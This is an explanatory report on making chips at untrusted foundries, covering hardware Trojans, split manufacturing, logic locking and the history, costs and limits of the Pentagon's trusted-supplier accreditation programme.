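# Trusted Foundries, Split Manufacturing and Logic Locking: Making Chips in Factories One Does Not Trust

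## How chips are made and what an untrusted factory could do

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon that carries transistors, often billions of them, and the metal wiring that joins them into a circuit. Most companies that design advanced chips own no factory, so they send their designs to a foundry (or fab), a factory that makes chips for customers. The foundry needs a complete drawing of the circuit to make the chips. A dishonest foundry, or a single dishonest employee, could use that drawing to copy the design, make extra chips to sell, or alter the circuit before production. The customer would have great trouble finding such an alteration.

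According to *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, the US Department of Defense first publicly discussed malicious changes to chips in 2005. The department accredits trusted suppliers, whose people and processes it has vetted. Split manufacturing divides production between two factories, so that the one making the transistors never receives the design of the upper wiring. Logic locking adds gates to the circuit so that it computes correctly only after a trusted party loads a secret key into the finished chip.

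### Why designers own no factory

Chip companies originally made the chips they designed, and Intel and Samsung still do. In 1987 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) opened the first foundry that worked only for other firms, and companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm now design chips without owning a plant. The main reason is cost. *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2021) cites an estimate of $15–20 billion for a production line at the 3 nm process node. (A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology; smaller numbers are newer.) A plant that expensive loses money unless it runs close to capacity. Few designers sell enough chips to fill one, but a foundry can pool orders from many customers. A designer that distrusts every foundry at the newest node can spend billions on its own plant, settle for an older node at a foundry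 it trusts, or look for a way to use an untrusted foundry anyway.

### From specification to packaged chip

A chip that encrypts radio messages, for example, begins as a specification, which states what the chip must do, how fast it must run, how large it may be and how much power it may use. Engineers turn the specification into code in a language such as Verilog, which describes how data moves through the circuit from one clock tick to the next. They usually buy some blocks ready-made from other firms. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), prepared for Germany's Cyber Agency, traces who holds the design at each stage and who could tamper with it. During this early part of the design, the danger comes from the owner's staff, the design software and, less directly, the purchased blocks.

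Software then translates the code into a netlist, a list of the circuit's gates and the connections between them. A gate is a small group of transistors that performs one logical operation, such as AND. The gates are chosen from a library of standard cells, which are ready-drawn gates that suit one foundry's process. More software places the cells and routes the wires. The result is the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, and this is the only form of the design that the foundry receives. Some owners hand these steps to an outside design house, which may then hold the readable code.

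After receiving the layout, the foundry prepares the file and makes masks from it, or has a mask house make them. Masks are plates whose patterns are projected onto the silicon with light, one layer at a time. In the first stage of fabrication, the front end of line (FEOL), the foundry forms the transistors in the surface of the silicon. In the second, the back end of line (BEOL), it builds the metal wiring above them in layers joined by short vertical connections. Engineers number the metal layers from the bottom up as M1, M2 and so on. In split manufacturing, FEOL also includes the lowest metal layers, which the first foundry makes along with the transistors, and BEOL means only the layers that the designer withholds from that foundry. Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu, in *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property*, describe the FEOL alone as a mass of gates with most of the connections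 missing, and the BEOL alone as wiring with no gates. Making the FEOL requires a far more advanced plant than making the BEOL.

An ordinary foundry sees both halves. Its staff could edit the layout file or the masks. They could also change the dopants, the impurities that set a transistor's electrical behaviour, without changing any shape in the layout.

Next, a tester applies inputs to each chip and compares the outputs with those the design predicts, often reading internal values through scan chains, which are extra wiring that designers include for this purpose. A dishonest tester could pass bad chips or read out secrets. An assembly firm, or the foundry itself, then seals the chip in a package with external contacts. Whoever packages the chip cannot redraw the circuit at this stage, but could add a part, such as an antenna, inside the package. Someone then loads the secret data, here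 the encryption key. Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) call this step provisioning in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*. After that, a distributor could swap good chips for doctored ones, and a buyer could take a chip apart to learn how it works.

Sisejkovic and colleagues scored these points of access by estimating the effort of inserting a Trojan fitted to the design, E = κ/τ, and its impact, I = τ·δ. Here κ runs from 1 (the attacker has readable code) to 5 (the attacker has only a finished device), τ is 1 in surroundings the owner trusts and 2 elsewhere, and δ is 2 if the attacker can reach the design directly and 1 if not. A foundry employee who edits the layout has κ = 3, τ = 2 and δ = 2, which gives an effort of 1.5 and an impact of 4. An employee of an outside design house who edits the code has κ = 1 and the same τ and δ, so the impact is still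 4 but the effort is only 0.5.

Those numbers are based on judgement rather than measurement. Rekhi and colleagues, in a paper published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used a different method and also rated a malicious designer as a greater Trojan risk than a malicious manufacturer. A designer knows which input combinations almost never occur and can use one as a hidden trigger, while a manufacturer has to fit extra circuitry into a finished layout. Split manufacturing and logic locking nevertheless assume that the designer is honest, and neither protects against a flaw that is in the design before it reaches the factory.

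### The harms, and a yardstick for the remedies

Security engineers commonly sort threats by whether they affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. In chip production, confidentiality means that nobody learns or uses the design without the designer's permission. Integrity means that the finished chip does what the design specifies and nothing else. Availability means that the designer can get chips when it needs them and that the chips keep working.

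| Harm | What the foundry does | Property at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the design | Copies the layout, or works out the methods behind it, and uses them or passes them on | Confidentiality |
| Overproduction | Makes more chips than the customer ordered and sells the surplus | Confidentiality |
| Hardware Trojan | Changes the circuit maliciously | Integrity |
| Weakened reliability | Makes chips that wear out or fail early | Integrity, then availability once they fail |
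| Cut-off supply | Stops delivering | Availability |

Overproduction fits the scheme least well, since the foundry holds the design lawfully and simply makes more chips from it than agreed. Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks*, also treat it as a breach of confidentiality. They add that a foundry selling on the black market has no obligation to validate the surplus chips, so buyers may get poor ones.

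A Trojan breaks the chip's integrity, but in use it can also compromise confidentiality or availability. It might leak the encryption key or shut the radio down. It normally consists of a trigger, which waits for some event, and a payload, which does the damage. The trigger helps the Trojan escape detection during testing. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, observe that an attacker can choose a trigger that the tests are unlikely to hit. If the Trojan waits for one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion random numbers a second would need about 585 years, on average, to set it off.

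### What the factory has to understand

A foundry can overproduce a chip without understanding its circuit. Fraunhofer AISEC's *New study on the synthesis of cryptographic hardware implementations* explains that the tape-out, the package of data that the designer releases for production, contains all the information needed to manufacture the chip. The foundry only has to run more wafers, and cutting off supply is even easier.

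Making the radio chip leak its key is more difficult, because the attacker must find the wires that carry it. Perez and Pagliarini call recovering a netlist from the layout trivial for an expert. Working out what the gates do is harder, because the extracted netlist has no names or boundaries between modules. Sisejkovic and colleagues found that researchers had tried most of the published methods only on small circuits, and that the results depended on a good library of known blocks to match against. Human analysts still did much of the work. *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) describes a shift from early manual methods towards graph theory and machine learning, with several problems still unaddressed.

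An attacker may not need to understand the whole design, though. Perez and Pagliarini assume only that the attacker can recognise one encryption block inside a larger design. That seems fair for AES, the most widely used encryption standard, because its repeated rounds make its layout look regular. Published designs also help the attacker, as does an accomplice. Sisejkovic and colleagues describe a scenario in which an insider at the design firm reveals that a processor will control an aircraft, and others in the supply chain build, equip and install a Trojan for that use.

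The same study divides Trojans by whether the attacker must reverse-engineer the design first. A targeted Trojan, which requires this, might monitor a processor's instruction decoder for a chosen sequence of instructions and then halt the machine. A random Trojan, which does not, might invert an arbitrary wire when some arbitrary signal turns on. The attacker cannot predict whether a random Trojan will do serious damage, do none, or be detected in testing. Split manufacturing and logic locking both work by keeping the foundry from understanding the circuit, so they can obstruct targeted Trojans but do not stop a foundry from inserting random ones.

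Physical limits also constrain the attacker. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) concentrates on Trojans that add circuitry, which need empty space in the layout. Moving existing cells to make room could upset the circuit's timing, break manufacturing rules or overrun the usual three-month turnaround, and any of these might expose the attacker. Designers can shrink the free space but have not closed every gap. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams totalling 23 designers hardened layouts for a 7 nm process against three attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

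Some Trojans need no extra space on the chip. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who swaps one standard cell for another of the same size from the same library. The swap requires no other change to the production process, and one person with access to the files can make it. This weakens the argument that a manufacturer's additions are comparatively easy to spot.

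### Demonstrated attacks and the public record

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a foundry putting a Trojan into a customer's chip. In January 2023, Sisejkovic and colleagues wrote that they knew of no confirmed hardware Trojan of any origin outside research, and doubted that a company that found one would announce it. The best-known suspicion concerns a Syrian radar system that failed to warn of an incoming airstrike. Some people attributed the failure to Trojans in its electronics, but this remains speculation. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that someone had planted tiny chips on server circuit boards. The companies it named denied the story, and adding a chip to a board would not be a foundry's work in any case.

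Researchers, by contrast, have made Trojans that work in silicon. Perez and Pagliarini had a 65 nm test chip made with four encryption cores, each containing a Trojan. The Trojan is a ring oscillator, a loop of gates that draws power by switching continuously. It starts when the core finishes an encryption, takes the bits of the secret key two at a time, and runs at one of four speeds according to their values. Anyone measuring the chip's power consumption can then read off the key. The researchers inserted the Trojan with a standard function of commercial design software, meant for late bug fixes, that places new cells in the gaps of a finished layout. The attack took a little over an hour and succeeded on every sample they tested. But the same two people designed both the chip and the Trojan, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real foundry's internal checks would catch an employee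 editing a customer's file.

Yang and colleagues shrank the trigger itself to a single gate, built from a capacitor and a few transistors, whereas a conventional trigger that counts events takes hundreds of gates. The capacitor gains a little charge each time a chosen wire switches. When a program makes the wire switch often enough, the capacitor fills and flips a bit that gives the program control of the processor. This attack, too, worked on a fabricated chip.

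Other demonstrations involved attacks further from the foundry. *BSI's Analysis of Hardware Manipulations in Distributed Manufacturing Processes*, a study for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, concludes that an attacker could insert Trojans at almost every stage of development and production. Its experiments, according to idw's *Threat from Hardware Trojans* (2024), used circuit boards and reprogrammable chips. In one, the researchers hid additional chips under components on a laptop's main board, and the chips were barely visible even in X-rays.

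The evidence on the other harms is thin for a different reason, since it does not show that foundries caused them. Raj and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found a 154% rise in counterfeit chips traded internationally, but they cite it for recycled chips, and it does not measure how many came from overproducing foundries. Supply has failed, as in the 2021 semiconductor shortage that Rekhi and colleagues point to, but that shortage affected the whole market and was not a case of a foundry turning against one customer.

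The absence of confirmed Trojans is reassuring only to the extent that someone would probably have found one. Puschner and colleagues tested detection on chips from four process nodes, 90 nm down to 28 nm, by comparing electron-microscope images with layouts that differed from the chips in 40 places. They found 37 of the 40 differences, Halfacree reported in *Researchers Spot Silicon-Level Hardware Trojans in Chips*, and all the misses were at 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues later devised a method that missed none in the same images. Yet at every node they also found pairs of cells that looked the same or nearly so but had different, mostly opposite, functions, and they used such pairs to construct a backdoor in the design of an open-source processor core. This kind of imaging destroys the chip, so it can be used only on samples. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*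 (2022) notes that a foundry could put its Trojan into only part of a batch. A few clean samples would then be weak evidence that the rest were clean.

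## How the Pentagon accredits trusted chip suppliers

A buyer that cannot inspect every chip can vet the people who make them. The Department of Defense (the Department of War on recent official pages) adopted this approach after the US government tried owning a factory. Around 1990 the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-making and code-breaking agency, set up a chip plant at Fort Meade, Maryland. Chip plants need new equipment every few years to keep up. According to I-Connect007's trade column *Defense Speak Interpreted*, the government shut the Fort Meade plant down because of the growing expense.

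Commercial chip production was meanwhile moving abroad. In June 2003 a statement in the Congressional Record (2003) warned that East Asian subsidies were drawing chip factories to the region, particularly to China, and that the United States would in time lose its trusted sources of high-end chips. That October Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, issued a memo calling for a "Defense Trusted Integrated Circuit Strategy". According to the Department of Defense's *Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014), a report to Congress, the memo required officials to identify trusted factories for application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips designed for a particular use. They also had to develop ways of designing and testing chips for integrity, and to preserve a healthy commercial chip industry at home.

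Interim guidance followed in January 2004 and began work on a policy that the most critical military systems should use only trusted foundries for their custom chips, according to the Defense Acquisition University's page *Trusted IC Supplier Accreditation Program* (2011).

### The IBM contract

The Pentagon and the NSA started a pilot programme in 2004. The NSA formed a Trusted Access Program Office (TAPO) to manage a sole-source contract with IBM. According to Mak's *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015), testimony to Congress from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, IBM was the only US-based company that could make the leading-edge chips they needed in a trusted setting. "Leading-edge" then generally meant 90 nm or smaller.

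The contract was "take or pay", with ten one-year options running to fiscal 2013, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2006). Under such terms, a customer pays for an agreed amount whether or not it takes delivery, which gives a manufacturer a reason to reserve capacity for a customer whose orders are small.

The Department of Defense planned to spend $30 million on the programme in fiscal 2005. OSD's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2008) puts the annual figure at $41–43 million for 2007 to 2009. A later Department of Defense budget sheet, *Trusted Foundry*, records $39.5 million for 2009 and estimates $50.8 million for 2010, with about $36 million planned for each year after that. These figures cover only the Pentagon's own budget line, and the NSA also contributed, so they are not the full price of the IBM contract. They are still much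 smaller than the several billion dollars that Mak gave as the cost of building a leading-edge plant.

For this money, military programmes could have chips made in an up-to-date commercial factory. Pentagon officials chose the critical systems, and the office in charge of each system worked with the NSA on the design and delivery of the system's ASICs. In an internal notice from 2006, which The Intercept published, the NSA also advertised help with circuit design, packaging and failure analysis.

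The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, was already worried about supply. Mak quotes its February 2005 report, which found that the department had "no overall vision of its future microelectronics components needs" and dealt with problems as they arose. The board urged the department to plan before the loss of any one source became an emergency. In 2006 the Pentagon widened the programme, but only to firms with older technology. In 2015 Mak complained that the Pentagon's strategy had covered integrity and confidentiality but ignored the danger of depending on one company. By then IBM had transferred its chip factories to another owner.

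### From application to certificate

The 2006 expansion required vetting many firms, and the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) took on that job. DMEA is a Pentagon body that dates from 1997 and runs its own small chip plant near Sacramento. It later also became the sole manager of TAPO, according to a National Academies workshop report.

DMEA accredits each supplier for particular services, including design, mask making, fabrication, further processing of finished wafers, packaging and assembly, and testing. It also accredits aggregators, which combine several customers' designs for one production run, and brokers, which arrange services on a customer's behalf. The Trusted Foundry Program list of October 2016 has separate entries for General Dynamics sites in Minnesota and Arizona, each covering design and brokerage. DMEA's own plant is also on the list as an accredited supplier.

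The applicant pays for the security measures and for the staff who run them. It also pays for a cooperative research agreement with DMEA, the instrument through which the government sponsors its security clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency inspects the premises and grants clearances to the facility and its people, while DMEA audits the procedures. Chesebrough (2024), in *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers*, a presentation given as part of the programme's outreach, lists what a supplier needs besides the clearances:

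- systems for managing quality and for controlling changes to a design
- controls on the production process
- internal and external audits
- a plan, procedures and documents for chain of custody

Chain of custody is a continuous record of who held the design files, masks, wafers and chips. For a military radio's encryption chip, the record would have to cover the design house, mask maker, foundry, packager and tester, each accredited for its own step.

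DMEA's *Microelectronics Trusted Source* (2018), a certificate for BAE Systems Electronic Systems, places the company in Category 1A for design, aggregation, brokerage, packaging and assembly, and testing. It does not cover mask making or fabrication, so a chip that BAE designed would still need an accredited mask maker and foundry. The certificate ties Category 1A to Mission Assurance Category 1, the Pentagon's label at the time for systems on which deployed forces most depended, but does not explain the letter A. The category therefore indicates how critical a system the supplier may serve. It does not measure how advanced the supplier's technology is or grade its chips.

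DMEA must review each accreditation every year, and BAE's certificate came up for renewal after two years. A new owner may also need a new accreditation. SkyWater (2017) announced that its Minnesota plant had reached Category 1A within two weeks of the company's founding. SkyWater had taken the plant over from Cypress, which was already an accredited supplier, so DMEA was probably reviewing a site it knew again.

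Customers of an accredited firm do not automatically get the trusted service. The 2014 report advised military programmes to specify a "trusted flow", meaning production under the accredited procedures, in their contracts. According to Chesebrough (2023), this is legally necessary because Pentagon policy applies to the Pentagon's own organisations and not to contractors. If an office leaves the requirement out of its contract, or a contractor does not pass it down to the firm that orders the chip, the factory is not required to use the trusted flow.

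### Which chips the rule covers

Instruction 5200.44, the Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks (TSN)* (2012), requires programmes to buy certain chips and any related services from a trusted supplier whose processes DMEA has accredited. The rule covers chips that are custom-designed, custom-manufactured or tailored for a specific military use. It applies only when the chip is for a national security system, a system for which a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would have a high impact, or a system that officials consider critical to a military or intelligence mission.

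Most of the chips in military equipment fall outside the rule. The 2014 report put custom-manufactured ASICs at less than 2% of the chips the department acquired, though this understates their importance because a custom chip may do a system's most sensitive work. Other chips can do sensitive work too. Programmes often chose a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a standard commercial chip whose circuit the buyer configures after manufacture, because it cost less than an ASIC. Manufacturers were making FPGAs offshore at the time. The department advised using cleared people and premises to program FPGAs and mount them on boards, but this does not address a Trojan already in the silicon.

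The 2012 rule on ASICs had no exceptions, but programmes could not always follow it. Some older systems already used ASICs from unaccredited firms, and remaking them could cost too much or take too long. Under the 2014 report, programmes were to find other countermeasures when they could not arrange trusted services.

The Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024), which replaced the 2012 text, keeps the rule and adds a procedure for exceptions. If no trusted supplier is available, the head of the military department, defence agency or other component concerned must approve the purchase. The head must first consider a list of risk-management measures, including safer system design, testing, and intelligence about the supplier. The change makes a senior official answerable for each exception but sets no technical standard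 for the substitute chip.

### Vetted production and guaranteed access

The programme combines vetted production, which protects the integrity of a chip and the confidentiality of its design, with guaranteed access, which is meant to keep chips available. The Pentagon needs guaranteed access because it is an unattractive customer. Mak described its orders as small and unusual, sometimes for parts that it will need for decades. Commercial customers, by contrast, soon move on to newer technology.

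The Trusted Access Program Office (TAPO) runs a Trusted Supplier Program that offers government users multi-project wafer runs, in which several designs share a wafer, as well as dedicated prototypes, high- or low-volume production, and a library of standard circuit blocks. To order a dedicated prototype run, a customer files a request on TAPO's website. TAPO then contracts with a GlobalFoundries subsidiary to make the wafers, and the customer pays the whole cost. The customer must have a prototype run before moving to production.

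A firm can provide either service without the other. A packaging company may hold a certificate but have no obligation to reserve capacity for anyone, and a foundry could promise capacity without any cleared staff. The IBM contract obscured the distinction because, as the Potomac Institute observed, the government relied on one company for both. In a later article on the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, the institute similarly argues that a factory on American soil guarantees the Pentagon neither access nor chips free of malicious additions.

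Official policy now defines assured access and trusted microelectronics separately. The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) defines assured access as the ability to guarantee parts in the volumes and with the performance that the department needs. It defines trusted microelectronics as parts that the department can trust to work as intended and that have no exploitable vulnerabilities.

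### What accreditation leaves unexamined

Although that definition of trusted microelectronics concerns chips, DMEA accredits their suppliers. The 2025 instruction describes an accredited supplier as one that DMEA has found sufficiently trustworthy, based on evidence about the integrity of its "people and processes". The BAE certificate likewise expresses the department's confidence in an organisation. Such a certificate would mean little to a rival government, which has no reason to trust the people the US government has cleared.

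Accredited firms test chips, and some are accredited specifically for testing. However, the 2014 report acknowledged that conventional tests catch damage and crude counterfeits but not flaws deliberately hidden inside a chip. Finding those flaws takes slower methods, such as imaging, that need skilled staff and special equipment. TAPO's claim that trusted sources will "prevent" tampering therefore seems too strong. Clearances, change controls and audits make tampering harder and riskier, but they do not show that a particular chip is free of tampering.

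An insider already has much of the access that these measures deny to outsiders. A layout engineer with a clearance has legitimate reasons to edit a customer's file, and could add a Trojan with the bug-fix function that Perez and Pagliarini used. A second engineer might catch the Trojan by comparing the new layout with the released version and asking about every difference. But an auditor who sees only a log entry for an authorised revision by an authorised person will find nothing wrong. A clearance also doesn't guarantee how its holder will behave later. The NSA's 2006 notice about the Trusted Foundry is public because Edward Snowden, a contractor with a clearance, copied it along with many other files. Copying a document is much easier than altering a chip unnoticed, but accreditation relies on the same kind of vetting that failed to stop him.

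A compromised design tool could get past accreditation even if every employee at the supplier is loyal. Suppose an attacker has altered the software that turns a designer's code into a netlist to add a few gates. An honest engineer at an accredited design house runs it and approves the result. The chain-of-custody record correctly shows that no one altered the file as it passed between firms, and the foundry makes exactly the circuit it received. DMEA accredits design services, but its list has no category for companies that write design software.

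The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists two reports on ASICs from 25 August 2026, one of which sorts possible compromises into 18 categories, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). Rambus (2026), which sells security technology for chips, says in its summary of the advice that programmes must still use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver, but that the NSA counts design software, design scripts and bought-in circuit blocks among the things an adversary could compromise. It says the NSA recommends additional validation unless accredited suppliers do all of the chip's development and manufacture. Few chip designers write their own design software, so that recommendation probably applies to most ASICs.

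## What accreditation delivered, and the turn to evidence about each chip

By August 2014, ten years after the programme began, the Pentagon had 64 trusted suppliers, including IBM. Mak told Congress that fifteen of the others could make chips, but that none of them offered the leading-edge technology the department needed. Industry officials said that contractors had made minimal use of these suppliers, mainly for that reason. A military programme could choose among many accredited firms for an older chip, or for packaging and testing, but IBM was its only source for an advanced chip.

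### How the trusted factories changed hands

IBM's chip factories were unprofitable, and in October 2014 the company announced plans to transfer them to GlobalFoundries. *Trusted Access to Microelectronics* (Glum, 2024), by Ted Glum, a former director of DMEA, reports that IBM paid GlobalFoundries to take them. GlobalFoundries has its headquarters in the United States, but its main investor was Mubadala, an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. The deal therefore needed approval from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for security risks.

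The committee required GlobalFoundries to carry out the government contracts through an American subsidiary with a proxy board, made up of approved US citizens who act in place of the foreign owner. The transfer closed in July 2015. According to Blessing's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025), GlobalFoundries could then renew the contract each year until 2023.

This arrangement kept the service going but did not keep its technology current. In 2018 GlobalFoundries decided to stop at 12 nm, because smaller nodes would have required billions of dollars in investment. Production at those nodes was concentrated in Taiwan and South Korea. The trusted programme could not use factories there because, as Glum explains, its rules admitted only companies owned and operating in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia or New Zealand.

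In 2015 Mak reported that the Pentagon had no near-term alternative to the former IBM plants. The longer-term options, which included a government-owned factory and new ways of verifying chips, all carried risks. In October 2018 the Potomac Institute's *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* recommended split manufacturing as a backup for the GlobalFoundries plant.

### How advanced the trusted factories were

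Sources differ on the newest node that the trusted programme offered when GlobalFoundries made its decision. *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) reported that the government was working with a single GlobalFoundries plant, limited to 32 nm and larger. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) gives 90 nm, without citing a source. It argues that if the Pentagon had started building its own chips for artificial intelligence around 2018, its security rules would have confined it to that node.

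The two figures, 90 nm and 32 nm, may describe different plants. In a statement republished on TechPowerUp, GlobalFoundries named two trusted factories, in Burlington, Vermont, and East Fishkill, New York. Burlington's processes went down to about 90 nm, while East Fishkill's were more advanced. GlobalFoundries agreed to sell East Fishkill to ON Semiconductor in 2019, so 90 nm would fit the programme without that plant. The 90 nm figure may instead come from the old definition of "leading-edge", which meant 90 nm or smaller. For 2018, 32 nm is the better figure, since Merritt reported it at the time and GlobalFoundries still owned East Fishkill.

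On either figure, the trusted service was already well behind 12 nm. The 2018 decision limited how far the service could advance but removed nothing that military customers were already using. DMEA did not accredit GlobalFoundries' most advanced American factory, in Malta, New York, until May 2023 (GlobalFoundries, 2023).

In 2017, Merritt wrote, the Pentagon was developing technologies that would let it treat any foundry as a trusted source, and it hoped to use leading-edge processes at several factories by 2019. Seven years later, Glum still said that trusted chips at the newest nodes were unfeasible under any programme, though he considered the available nodes adequate for the chips that military programmes used most. Accreditation therefore provided reasonably good access to mature technology but not to the leading edge.

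### Cost, delay and waivers

In September 2023 the Pentagon gave GlobalFoundries a new ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion. Munoz's *US DoD signs billion-dollar semiconductor deal* reports that the company was to receive $17.3 million up front. The company's announcement, published by I-Connect007 as *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*, calls it the third ten-year contract in a row, a count that must include IBM's.

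The ceiling works out at $310 million a year, and the Pentagon budgeted roughly $40 million a year for the programme in the late 2000s. Comparing the two exaggerates the increase, because the earlier figure was one department's budget line, while the new one is an upper limit that probably includes the chips military customers order. The contract also gives these customers access to GlobalFoundries' design tools and library of circuit blocks.

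The cost of delay is harder to estimate. The National Academies describe a billion-dollar Air Force project to make GPS resistant to jamming. Engineers finished the design quickly, but officials then spent years working through regulations to justify using US facilities. In the same study, the Academies argue that the trusted programme cut the Pentagon off from modern circuit blocks and manufacturing, because the advanced chip industry used other factories.

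Accreditation does not explain all of this. The National Academies also conclude that the Pentagon would struggle to design competitive chips at the newest nodes even if a modern factory made them for free. A single advanced commercial chip can cost up to a billion dollars to develop, and its maker recovers the money by selling millions of copies. A military order would be far too small to recover that cost, even if it grew from 10,000 chips to 100,000.

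Military programmes could also avoid the trusted suppliers. Blessing writes that the department often waived the requirement for financial or scheduling reasons, and that many contractors got around the rules as a result. He gives no count of the waivers, so it is unclear what share of the chips covered by the rule came from accredited firms. He also points out that the department has published no performance thresholds for the use of trusted chips, which leaves officials without a public standard for judging how much security a programme would lose through a waiver.

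Accredited firms had no guarantee of orders. They paid for clearances and audits and could then use their status when they bid for government work. If customers could get waivers to save money, those firms had less reason to keep paying.

### Dependence on Intel

For newer technology, the Pentagon turned to Intel, hiring it in 2021 to provide foundry services for prototype chips under the Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes – Commercial (RAMP-C) programme. The work centres on 18A, a process several generations ahead of anything GlobalFoundries offers. In 2024 the Pentagon awarded Intel $3 billion in CHIPS Act money for Secure Enclave, a programme to make advanced chips for military use.

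Blessing warned in November 2025 that this could repeat the earlier dependence on one company. He wrote that Intel's long-term commitment to 18A and the commercial future of its manufacturing business were both uncertain. If Intel dropped 18A, engineers would have to redo much of the physical design and retest the result, because a layout suits only one foundry's process. He recommended that Intel regularly update its users on its plans and that users prepare alternatives in case it phases out 18A.

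Older trusted factories can be sold too. In 2026 the quantum-computing company IonQ agreed to buy SkyWater, the accredited foundry in Minnesota. A security review of a supplier's people and ownership can go out of date even if the equipment stays in place.

### What the absence of known Trojans shows

Glum writes that no known malicious part has come from an accredited supplier in more than 15 years. This is the one direct piece of evidence he offers for the programme's security, and it is part of why he calls the programme "highly successful and proven".

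The value of that record depends on how likely anyone was to find a Trojan. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has put a Trojan into a trusted chip, and a 5% chance that, if someone has, the public would have heard of it by now. The public silence should then lower the first estimate only to about 9.5%. If the chance of public discovery were 90%, the same silence would lower it to about 1%.

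The chance that a Trojan would be found and reported is unknown but probably low, since conventional tests miss well-hidden Trojans and anyone who found one might keep quiet. The trusted production route does not include a full check of each chip either. Prototype customers typically receive silicon that nobody has yet tested for correct function, according to the Trusted Access Program Office's *Foundry Flow*, and have to test it themselves.

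Ordinary commercial foundries have no publicly confirmed Trojans either, so comparing them with accredited foundries does not show whether accreditation helped. Accreditation may well have deterred attackers, but the record would be equally clean if nobody had tried to insert a Trojan, or if someone had done so undetected.

### From trusted suppliers to measured assurance

Congress pressed the Pentagon to find another basis for trusting its chips. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020 required it to set security standards for its microelectronics supply chain by January 2021. The department's main response was Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance, an effort to buy from commercial factories while measuring or checking each chip and its production for evidence that the chip's confidentiality, integrity and availability were intact.

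Congress ordered an independent review of the effort, which Victoria Coleman, then the Air Force's chief scientist, presented in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023). The following year the National Academies found that the department was three years behind the deadline. They attributed the delay partly to the pandemic and partly to how hard it was to design and staff the new procedures. They recommended moving faster to evidence-based assurance and wanted programme managers, once the system existed, to be able to buy commercially made custom chips without further review.

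The Pentagon made this approach policy in 2025 with Instruction 5200.50, which requires officials to base decisions about microelectronics on evidence. According to Blessing, its main purpose is to give them more ways to manage risk when no trusted supplier is available. The instruction therefore adds to accreditation without replacing it. Senior officials can still waive its requirements, and waivers weakened the older rule.

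### Three levels and five factors

How much evidence a chip needs depends on what would happen if it failed. The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defines three levels of assurance for custom and configurable chips on this basis. At level 1, a failure would reduce some government capability but leave the essential ones available. Level 3 is for systems whose failure could cause "exceptionally grave harm" or threaten the government's existence, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *NSA Posts Cybersecurity Technical Report on DOD's Customizable Microelectronics*. Level 2 lies between them. Because the level depends on how the chip is used, the same model could need level 1 assurance in one system and level 3 in another.

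Each level also corresponds to a class of attack, which the NSA describes using five factors. Its *DoD Microelectronics FPGA LoA1 Best Practices* sets out these factors for configurable chips at level 1, which covers the attacks most likely to occur because they are cheap and rewarding.

| Factor | What it describes | Attack at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | How many points in production the attacker must reach | One available point |
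| Technology | How sophisticated the attacker's methods must be | Existing public technology |
| Investment | What resources the attack takes | Minimal |
| Value of effect | What the attack achieves | Disables or subverts the system |
| Targetability | How well the attacker can direct the attack at a chosen system, effect and time | Inherently targetable and controllable |

The NSA applied the same factors to ASICs in August 2026, in the two reports it published with the Pentagon's hardware assurance laboratories. One is the catalogue of 18 threat categories. It matches each threat with countermeasures, according to Jamison (2026) in *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats*. The other covers level 1, which is for the least critical systems, and the NSA plans two more reports for the higher levels.

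The threats in the reports extend well beyond the foundry to a chip's whole production. Rambus's list runs from design requirements and netlists to packaging, delivery and user documentation. Each programme must work out which threats matter to it and then choose among several countermeasures, such as limiting who may edit a design file or setting tests that a purchased circuit block must pass.

The choice makes the guidance practical, but it means two chips at the same level may come with quite different evidence. Much of that evidence will still concern people and procedures, as it does in accreditation. The threat assessments rest on public examples and expert opinion, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*.

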